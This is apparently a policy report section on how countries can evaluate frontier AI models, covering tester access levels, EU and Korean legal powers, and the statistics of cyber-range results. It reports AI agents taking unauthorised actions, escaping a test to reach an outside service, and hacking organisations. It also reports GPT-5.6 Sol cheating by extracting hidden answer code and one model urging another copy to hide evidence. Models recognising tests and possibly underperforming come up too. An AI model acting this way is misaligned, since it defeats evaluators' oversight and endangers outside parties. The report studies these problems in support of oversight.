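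Belfield acknowledges the plan's main assumption, that frontier models will keep needing enormous, visible concentrations of computing power. The plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures suggest that algorithms are already improving quickly. A dependent state would also have to accept that it needed the agency's certificate to get chips, and the agreement would build on existing American export controls.

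The fourth proposal depends on spreading training over many sites. In *Access is Not Safety*, published by Uppsala University in August 2026, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They argue that access to a foreign model does not change how its developer trained it, and that training choices, such as which behaviour to reward, determine much of a model's safety. Each country would contribute what it has. Sweden, for example, could offer low-carbon electricity and researchers. Members would have guaranteed access to the models and a say in how they were made.

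The two researchers concede that Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and that distributed training would let countries combine their chips but wouldn't give them more. They also concede that nobody has demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest models, and that a partnership would not automatically put safety first. Its members would be testing a product they had paid for, which is the same conflict of interest that South Korea faces at home. If the techniques work, they would also make it easier to hide a training run from the inspectors in Belfield's plan.

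### Why a country needs both

A small country might reasonably ask why it should test models at all when Britain publishes so much. In August 2026, for example, the British institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests (Dong, 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). Anyone could read the finding for free.

Relying on published results works only as long as the publisher keeps publishing, and the US government has already stopped. It also works badly for a reader who cannot check the results. In the pilot, three competent institutes needed each other's code to find out why their mathematics scores differed. An institute that has never run such a test would not know which setting to ask about. Checking requires people who can rerun part of a test and understand the transcripts, though not a full copy of the partner's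 laboratory.

Skill also gives a country something to exchange. France brought a cyber benchmark to the second exercise, and Kenya brought fraud tasks that the larger institutes had not written. Britain has received the most in return. According to CEPA, the British institute was the only non-American body allowed to judge the safety of the original Claude Mythos, and it published a warning about the model's hacking ability within a week. Before GPT-5 was released in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

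But skill does not fully explain Britain's position. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the American government is "very robust" and builds on the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. South Korea is outside that alliance, so even if its testers were as skilled as Britain's, it could still hear about a dangerous model later than Britain.

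Cooperation gives a country help that domestic spending cannot easily buy. A Korean team can learn to run Cybench by itself, but it needs a partner to tell it whether its score is normal. It may also need partners for tests that require rare expertise or secret information it does not have.

### Where the two conflict

The results that partners most need are often the ones a government wants to keep secret. In July 2026 the Canadian institute proposed a compromise, which UK AISI summarises. Testers would publish the purpose and method of an evaluation but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. This is sensible for the public, but a foreign ministry that receives a verdict without the test behind it still has to trust the tester. Close allies can share the details through secure channels, so secrecy tends to favour countries that already share intelligence.

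*AI Safety Institutes* notes that the EU's AI Office, unlike other institutes, has legally guaranteed access to models, and that such differences in legal powers can make it harder to share data. A developer that voluntarily shows Britain's institute an embarrassing flaw may not want a regulator in Brussels to learn of it. Members of the network could promise to keep such findings from regulators, but a member that is itself a regulator would find it awkward to agree.

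Distrust is deeper between rival blocs. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that China cannot separate tests based on closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them. The US government, meanwhile, sees little value in Chinese safety pledges that outsiders cannot verify. Dong proposes relying on verification instead of waiting for trust. Cold War rivals checked each other's weapons with seismic monitors and satellites, and AI developers could similarly keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography can already prove some facts about a system without revealing its weights.

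The proposal is attractive because it requires little goodwill, but rivals would still have to agree on what to test, and Dong expects them to argue about it. Dong also admits that models that behave differently under test would frustrate any inspector. A narrower kind of cooperation may come first. Bradley can imagine Western institutes warning China about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, since an epidemic would threaten both sides. Smaller countries have their own reason to stay in contact with both sides. Kenya already belongs to the network, and China's new organisation is courting Africa.

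The strongest objection to joint testing is that a partner can withdraw. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, even the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO lost access to Mythos in June 2026.

Supporters of joint testing can reply that much of what the network has built would remain usable if the United States left. The third exercise went ahead without the United States. Inspect, the British testing software, and Moonshot, its Singaporean counterpart, are open source, and Singapore published the translated prompts from the second exercise. The other nine members could use these tools and prompts now on any open-weight model, including Chinese ones. They would still need the developer's consent to test a closed American model.

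## Whether an outside tester can see enough of the model

A developer that consents to a test still decides how much of the model the tester may see. Most outside testers get black-box access, so they can send requests and read the replies but cannot look inside the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing this way to doing biology without a microscope.

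Suppose a security ministry wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. The attacker would have to break into an electricity company's office network, move from there into the control systems that operate its circuit breakers, and cut the supply. Testers can build a harmless copy of such a network and measure how far the model gets. The conclusions they can draw from the result depend on their access to the model.

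### From a customer's account to the training records

With an ordinary customer account, the ministry can test whether the product refuses a harmful request and whether disguising the request as maintenance work gets round the refusal. This shows what an amateur could get from the product today, but not whether the model could do what it refuses to do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that request limits can leave testers with too few attempts for reliable statistics. The ministry also cannot start testing until the product is released, when attackers get access too.

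With the developer's help, testers can use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse requests, and switch off the filters around it. The British AI Security Institute wants access to both this version and the one that will go on sale. If only the helpful-only version gets through the copied network, the ministry learns that the safeguards alone keep the ability from customers, and that anyone who bypassed them or stole the weights would gain it. If both versions fail, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. Sending requests alone has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

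Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the raw text can help explain a failure. Suppose the model reaches the control systems and stops. Its reasoning may show that it misread an equipment manual, a mistake that a human accomplice could correct, or that it identified the exercise as a test and held back. Logs of the filters' decisions show whether a filter cut the attempt short. But the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer, so an innocent-looking transcript doesn't prove good behaviour.

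Some developers can also supply the probability that the model assigned to each fragment of its reply. Testers can use these probabilities to estimate how likely some rare outcomes are from far fewer runs than they would need to observe one, at least when the answer is short. For example, if a model gets a crucial step right once in a thousand attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. An attacker who automates the work can make that many attempts, but a tester with a week and a request limit may not be able to.

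Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on chosen examples, such as solved exercises on industrial control systems. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could do the same, so testing the model after fine-tuning helps estimate what the most capable attackers could do with it. If the model succeeds at a task after a little extra training, its earlier failure was poor evidence of what it can do. Testers may also teach the model something it could not do before, so the British institute keeps its practice tasks separate from the ones it scores. Failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of safety than failure before it, but another team with better examples might still succeed.

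White-box access extends to the model's internal workings, so testers can observe and alter its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a request. Tlaie and Farrell describe methods for tracing which internal features led to an answer, for erasing a concept to see whether the behaviour changes, and for detecting hidden triggers. Hidden triggers are a separate risk to the grid because the electricity company may itself use the model to write software, and a saboteur could have trained the model to insert a flaw whenever the company's name appears. Testers who can only send requests would have to guess the trigger, whereas internal access gives them a better chance of finding it.

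Tlaie and Farrell also argue that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful abilities wherever the model is used. But they concede that even developers understand these internals poorly, and that a model behaves so differently across applications that it is hard to rate its risk in absolute terms. A ministry should take this concession seriously, because finding that a model represents circuit breakers internally would not show that it could get through a real company's network.

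Training records show what data the model learned from. Charnock and colleagues describe several levels of disclosure. A cautious developer might only list the topics it excluded. A more open one would estimate how much potentially dangerous material got past its filters, and the most open would let testers search the data under supervision. Testers could then check whether the data included control-system manuals or their own test tasks. If it included the tasks, a high score might only reflect memorization. The developer's internal test reports would show whether its own staff got further with the model than outside testers did. But a model can combine ordinary engineering with ordinary hacking, so training data free of dangerous material doesn't rule out the ability to attack control systems. The records also come from the company itself, so testers need other evidence that they are complete.

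Deep access therefore matters most when a test finds nothing. If the public version can get through the copied network, the ministry has been warned and doesn't need to see the weights. If the model fails, each further level of access rules out some of the possible explanations for the failure, innocent or not.

How much outside testers can find also depends on how long they have the model. They had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, although under the EU's code of practice at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. The British institute tries to save time by writing its tests, and even a draft of its report, before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most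 of the work on an earlier, similar version, but it doesn't yet know how similar the two would have to be.

The EU code requires developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates; the ability to fine-tune the model and a partial view of its internals for a significant jump in ability; and full internal access when a release decision depends on the result. This is their reading of the code and does not bind the Commission. Alejandro Tlaie co-wrote both of these papers, which argue for deeper access, so a developer might reasonably want a second opinion on how much full internal access adds.

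### Deep access without handing over the weights

Testers can study a model closely without removing its weights from the developer's premises. In a secure room there, they can read confidential records and run experiments under supervision. Other industries already use the necessary precautions, such as screening staff, escorting visitors and setting accounts to expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise material that nobody outside the developer may read. The summary would keep the material confidential, but the testers would also have to trust the system that wrote it.

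Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site testing the best format, but not yet feasible. Testers who work on site give up their own computers and tools, and may have to leave their notes behind. Another institute cannot easily repeat their work. An order like the June 2026 one could also shut out a Korean team in California.

Remote testing on the developer's computers saves testers from having to travel. The tester sends a program, the developer's machines run it on the model, and only the results come back. The most permissive version lets testers run any experiment as long as they don't copy the weights. But testers lose secrecy. A realistic test of an attack on the Korean grid would contain details of the grid, and the developer's engineers could read them. The British institute asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, but a foreign institute has no simple way to check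 that a company keeps such a promise. Testers could use an invented electricity company instead, but the test would be somewhat less realistic.

Better hardware may eventually ease this problem. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner, so it could protect both the tester's questions and the developer's weights. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools are still too inefficient to use reliably on very large computations, and that enclaves need every party online at the same time.

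A restricted query interface is the narrowest of the three arrangements. It offers a fixed set of operations, such as returning probabilities, showing some activations or training the model on uploaded examples. A developer can provide it to testers anywhere, and some already sell fine-tuning to customers in much the same way. But testers can run only the experiments that those operations allow. If they suspect that the model is hiding an ability in a way nobody anticipated, the operation they need may be missing. They also have to trust that the model behind the interface is the one customers will use.

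### Access by agreement

In Britain, every level of access depends on the developer's consent. Besides the helpful-only version, the institute asks for fine-tuning access and regular talks with the engineers who tested the model in-house. A developer can withhold consent without warning, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic let similar American organisations test the model before launch. Anthropic had never before excluded the British institute from its pre-release tests. Developers are also formally free to refuse American agencies early access, which lasts up to 30 days.

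### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 allows it to demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. It may do so to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models, or when the documents are not enough to judge compliance.

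For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through a query interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to cover fine-tuning and internal activations. But the article does not mention weights or training data, so a reluctant developer could dispute how much access the Commission may request.

The Commission can fine an AI provider for denying access to a model or for answering a request with false, incomplete or misleading information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

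The Commission used Article 91 to send its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them. The questions covered protection against security threats, independent external testing, and monitoring after release, as Soares reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

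At first these requests went mainly to companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office, and in September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was pursuing both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

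There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92. Cornelißen's timeline of enforcement up to mid-September includes no evaluation, and the October reports describe further questions to companies. An unsatisfactory answer would be one of the grounds for an evaluation.

Lawyers disagree about whether these powers apply before a model goes on sale. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate unreleased models. The Commission says that developers' duties begin with a model's main training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises difficult questions. In the power-grid test, the answer determines whether the Commission can demand a warning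 before attackers get the model or only an explanation afterwards.

A right to information is also of limited use when nobody knows what to ask for. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report required by the Act about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower channel, through which it could receive training or incident records that a company would rather not disclose.

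Europe's best-known access to a restricted model came through negotiation. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 after what a spokesman called "constructive engagement", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier and that ENISA still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, so the threat of Article 92 may have helped. But American export controls had blocked the original offer, and their removal may explain the timing just as well.

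### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, to set up a system for handling safety incidents, and to report the results to the science minister. These duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the ministry can add further conditions. Large foreign providers without an office in the country must appoint a Korean representative.

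When the minister suspects a violation or receives a complaint, the ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to correct the problem. These powers resemble those in Article 91, but they apply only after a suspicion or complaint. The Act has no clear counterpart to Article 92 and does not spell out a right to test a model with its safeguards off, fine-tune it or examine its internals. An inspection of a sales office in Seoul would also not cover servers in the United States.

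The penalties are also small for a frontier developer, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). The science ministry promised to impose no fines for at least the first year and to investigate only serious cases. The Act therefore did little to help South Korea get access to Mythos or any other closed model in 2026. A useful amendment would add a right to evaluate models, with fines tied to turnover as in the EU.

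### What a country can learn without a legal right

Even without leverage over a foreign developer, a national institute can test the public product in its own language and on copies of its own networks, and repeat the tests after each update. But it cannot test a model available only to approved partners. The developer may also close the institute's account if its testers keep asking how to break into utilities.

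Testers of open-weight models can see nearly everything except the training records, which developers seldom publish with the weights. If Korean testers ran Kimi K3 on their own computers, they could also use real details of the national grid, because nobody outside the building would see the test. Any attacker with enough computing power could get the same help from the model, so the result is a minimum estimate of the threat. The actual threat could be greater, because the leading closed models are better at hacking than Kimi K3.

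A national institute could also use open-weight models to find out how much testers miss when they have only a customer's access. Its staff would test Kimi K3 with that access, then again with fine-tuning and access to the model's internals. If the second round found many abilities that the first had missed, the staff would know to distrust a customer-level test of a closed American model. The comparison would be a rough guide, since closed models have different training and safeguards, but it would be better than assuming the customer-level test had found everything.

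A country with a large market can obtain more access to a model in return for letting it be sold there, though even the EU has had to wait for some models. A smaller country that made evaluation a condition of sale would risk losing the product. It would also gain little protection against an attacker abroad, who could still use the model elsewhere.

Procurement is a more realistic tool for a country of South Korea's size. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing contracts, with the strictest terms for fields such as health and defence. Before signing, a ministry or an electricity company could require the supplier to let the Korean AISI test the model with reduced safeguards, to announce changes in advance and to keep the tested version available. If several governments asked for the same terms, a developer would have to prepare only one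 arrangement. These contracts would cover only the models the country buys. To test other models that an attacker might use, the AISI would still depend on public access, published weights or the developer's goodwill.

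## Whether the tests can support a security decision

Even with full access to a model, a tester can only produce a score, but a minister has to make decisions for the country, such as whether to tell hospitals to patch their systems this week. Using tests to judge national risk involves choosing tasks, eliciting the model's best performance, scoring it, comparing it with what people can do, and inferring what would happen in a real attack. An error at any of these steps carries through to the decision. Most of the evidence below concerns cyber attacks, where governments have published the most detailed results.

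### From a score to a national risk

Testers have to choose tasks that stand in for the harm they worry about. The British AISI uses narrow tasks, which test one skill each at four levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. A model may have all the separate skills and still fail to combine them, so good scores on narrow tasks can overstate the danger. Tasks can also become too easy. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its main measure took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR needed much longer ones to keep up with the models.

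How testers elicit a model's abilities affects every score, as the network's first joint exercise showed. Testers also limit how much text a model may process in each attempt. This makes comparisons fair and costs predictable, but a foreign intelligence service can spend more than the limit allows. A score is therefore usually closer to the minimum a model can do than the maximum, so low scores are less trustworthy than high ones.

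Scoring is simplest when a task has a clear end, but many tests give partial credit. ExploitBench awards credit for each stage towards a working attack, so a model can score 32 per cent without completing one. On a cyber range, testers count the steps a model completes. A model that reaches step 16 of 32 has not necessarily caused half the damage, because the steps differ in difficulty and the most valuable data may be at the end.

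Officials find scores easier to understand when testers compare models with people. The British AISI reports that in 2025 models started completing cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they had managed only apprentice-level tasks. But this comparison can overstate a model's ability, because an expert who can do one of these tasks can usually do many related ones, and a model may not be able to. It can also understate the threat, because an attacker can run many copies of a model at once.

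The weakest step is inferring from test results how a model would perform in a real attack. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented some results, so its operators had to check its work by hand. A high score on a cyber range would not have revealed this need for checking.

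*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may be slow to adopt new tools, or defenders may be slow to notice attacks. A national assessment therefore needs intelligence about who wants to attack and what they can already do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, combines such information in its threat assessments. It words its judgements on a fixed scale, where a phrase such as "realistic possibility" means a set range of probabilities. This lets a minister see how unsure the analysts are, but the analysts still have to use judgement to choose the phrase, because no formula converts a benchmark score into a probability of attack.

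### The Kimi K3 assessment

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in the days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, and The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack from start to finish. The average ExploitBench score for the American models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

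| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed on the range, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two strongest |

Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, which reached step 11 on the range. The private evaluator Irregular found a similar pattern with different tasks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable on long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before, but produced no verified solution on Irregular's harder set of challenges. Because separate testers agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one benchmark.

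The institutes called their assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability therefore depends on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for an attacker to find.

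### How much 41 tasks and ten attempts can prove

Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, but the 95 per cent upper bound on its true success rate is still about 7 per cent. A model with that rate would fail all 41 tasks about one time in twenty (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05). An attacker using it on 100 comparable software flaws would expect about seven successes, and might need only one. To bring the bound below 1 per cent, testers would need 299 tasks without a success, more than seven times the current number.

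The gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models on this test is still real. The closed models succeeded on about 49 per cent of the tasks, and Kimi K3 would be far below that even if its true success rate were 7 per cent.

The range results are less certain. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and six in ten with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the two intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability (the p-value) of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally good. The two-sided p-value is about 0.06 for one success against six and about 0.02 for one against seven. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so one extra success by the closed model is enough to make the result significant, and a security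 decision should not depend on a change that small.

The comparison also makes the closed models look slightly better than they are. Four public closed models had completed the range, and the institutes quoted the success rates of the best two. Picking the top performers after seeing the results tends to exaggerate a gap, because some of them were probably lucky. The average number of steps is better evidence because it also reflects failed attempts, and Kimi K3 is well behind on that measure too.

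More attempts would have reduced the uncertainty fairly cheaply. If the institutes had run each model twenty times and seen the same proportions, with two successes for one model and twelve for the other, the p-value would have fallen to about 0.002. In March 2026, the NCSC reported a cost of roughly £65 per attempt at a simulated company attack. At that price, ten more runs would have cost about £650, though Kimi K3's price may have been different. Time was probably a tighter limit than money, because the weights were due within days.

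These calculations account only for chance and assume that the tasks are a fair sample of what an attacker would face. But all 41 flaws came from one component of one browser, and all ten attempts were made on one invented network. A hospital with older software and a better security team could be easier or harder to attack, and further runs on the same network would not show which.

### What a minister could conclude

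A minister who read the assessment on 23 July could conclude that Kimi K3 was able to attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone had given it a way in. A single success is enough to show this. The minister could also conclude that the model's safeguards would not stop such an attempt, and that it was much worse than the best closed models at turning software flaws into attacks. These findings were enough to justify an urgent warning to organisations with poor security. Such a warning is easy to issue, and its advice would have been worth following even if the test had exaggerated the danger.

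The assessment could not show that Kimi K3 was incapable of full code execution, or that a well-defended network was safe from it. It also did not measure how much the model would help a moderately skilled criminal, or how many criminals would use it. A minister would have needed evidence on these points before banning the model from government systems or telling the public that it posed no new threat.

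The table was also not a ranking of danger to the public, because ordinary customers get the American models only with their safeguards on. A criminal who cannot get past a closed model's filters may find the weaker open-weight model more useful.

### Results that went out of date

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC found in March 2026 that over eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier. No public model finished the attack. The models did much worse where they had little training data or had to manage several processes at once, and their activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect.

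The British government then wrote to business leaders. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that the government cited AISI's finding that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. The letter recommended the same precautions as for ordinary cyber threats, including an official certification scheme for basic security. The test results could easily support this advice, because it didn't depend on exactly how dangerous the models were.

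The reassuring part of the March finding held only until April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model completed it in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten. AISI concluded that estimates of frontier ability can change without a new model release. A national institute that tests only at launch can miss such a change.

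On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its true success rate on this network above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Its median run took 15.4 hours, much longer than the five hours in the headline, and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

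AISI attached many caveats to this result too. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond, ran without some of Windows' built-in defences, and used none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A set-up error gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Zorz reports AISI's view that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could each improve the results. The test could therefore overstate or understate what the models can do, and the set-up error makes the perfect record weaker evidence than it appears.

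Shanklin reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) that AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer". The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations to reassess their resilience. This message is stronger than the one in spring, but the evidence supports it. National plans based on the March finding would have been eight months out of date.

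In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3 with reduced ability to carry out cyber attacks, and said it planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Testing the claim of reduced ability is harder than testing the original model, because testers would have to show that an ability is missing and that retraining cannot restore it. Copies of the unrestricted Kimi K3 also remain in circulation.

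### Models that distort their own tests

Recent models sometimes behave in ways that make their own test scores unreliable. The discussion so far has left this out by treating models as passive objects, like cars in a crash test.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

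| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the interval around the middle estimate extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The choice of how to count cheating also affects the model's ranking. On the lowest estimate, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. None of the treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it honestly, so counting the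 run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill, though a security ministry would have some interest in whether a model can find hidden ways round restrictions.

METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but an outside evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's numbers because its own measurement had failed. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

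Models can also recognise tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and some agents in the international network's third exercise noticed that they were in a simulation. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy. This weakens any reassuring result, because a model that behaves well under test might not do so in ordinary use, although recognising a test does not prove that a model behaved differently.

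A model that recognises a test could also underperform without saying so. Suppose it would complete 16 per cent of a set of hacking tasks in ordinary use but completes only 10 per cent under evaluation. A tester who saw only the lower figure would underestimate its ability by more than a third. Rost concludes that a law requiring evaluation is not sufficient if models can conceal abilities from their testers.

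Covert underperformance can make a model's failure on a test less informative. It does not cast doubt on a success like the one on Zero Energy, because a model cannot fake control of a network if the testers check the result properly.

### Countermeasures and their limits

Testers usually find cheating by reading transcripts, which is the most basic defence. METR also had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without some of its safeguards. When an estimate depends on how cheating is scored, testers can publish the result under each scoring method, as METR did, so that readers can see how much it changes. But they can only do this for the cheating they detect. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. Clearer rules might reduce the problem, though a tester who keeps rewriting the instructions until the model behaves may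 end up measuring the effect of the instructions rather than the model.

Testers can look for underperformance by giving a model the same task under two descriptions and comparing the scores. A Korean institute could do this with any model it can use, presenting a security task once as an official evaluation and once as routine maintenance. The method only works if the testers correctly guess which difference in the descriptions affects the model's behaviour, and if the model does not recognise both versions as tests. It also needs many tasks, because ten attempts are too few to detect a difference between scores of 10 and 16 per cent. If the testers have enough access to fine-tune the model, doing so may also bring out an ability that it did not show.

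If developers punish a model during training for writing about its bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing about them while still acting on them. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning. It also took some comfort from the model's open misbehaviour, which suggests that OpenAI would have detected something worse. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR thinks an outside tester could not tell in an ordinary pre-release test whether such a model had improved or was hiding its faults better, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

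Better tests can more easily strengthen evidence that a model is dangerous than evidence that it is safe. Rost contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material. Unlike a centrifuge, a model may react to being tested, and evaluators may need to match its abilities to assess it. The contrast is somewhat overstated, since states have hidden whole nuclear programmes from inspectors, but it identifies a real weakness in plans to certify models as safe from test results alone. A more cautious rule would be to act when a test confirms a dangerous capability, and to treat a failure to find one as provisional, repeating the test whenever the model, its tools or the test methods improve.

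### Dangers without an agreed test

A model's ability to carry out cyber attacks is unusually easy to test, because the model either takes control of a simulated network or doesn't. Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own course and people can no longer correct or stop it, has no equivalent pass-or-fail test. It would depend on what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its operators contain it, and there is no past case to check a forecast against.

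Testers measure parts of the problem. Rost reports that in AISI's evaluations some models succeeded on more than 60 per cent of benchmark tasks related to copying themselves, although real-world replication remained unlikely under current conditions. METR concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities instead of its tendencies because it judged that capability was still the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. This was reasonable for a model that could not yet do much harm by itself, but METR expects tendencies to matter more as models improve. A model that recognises tests can also disguise its tendencies more easily than its capabilities.

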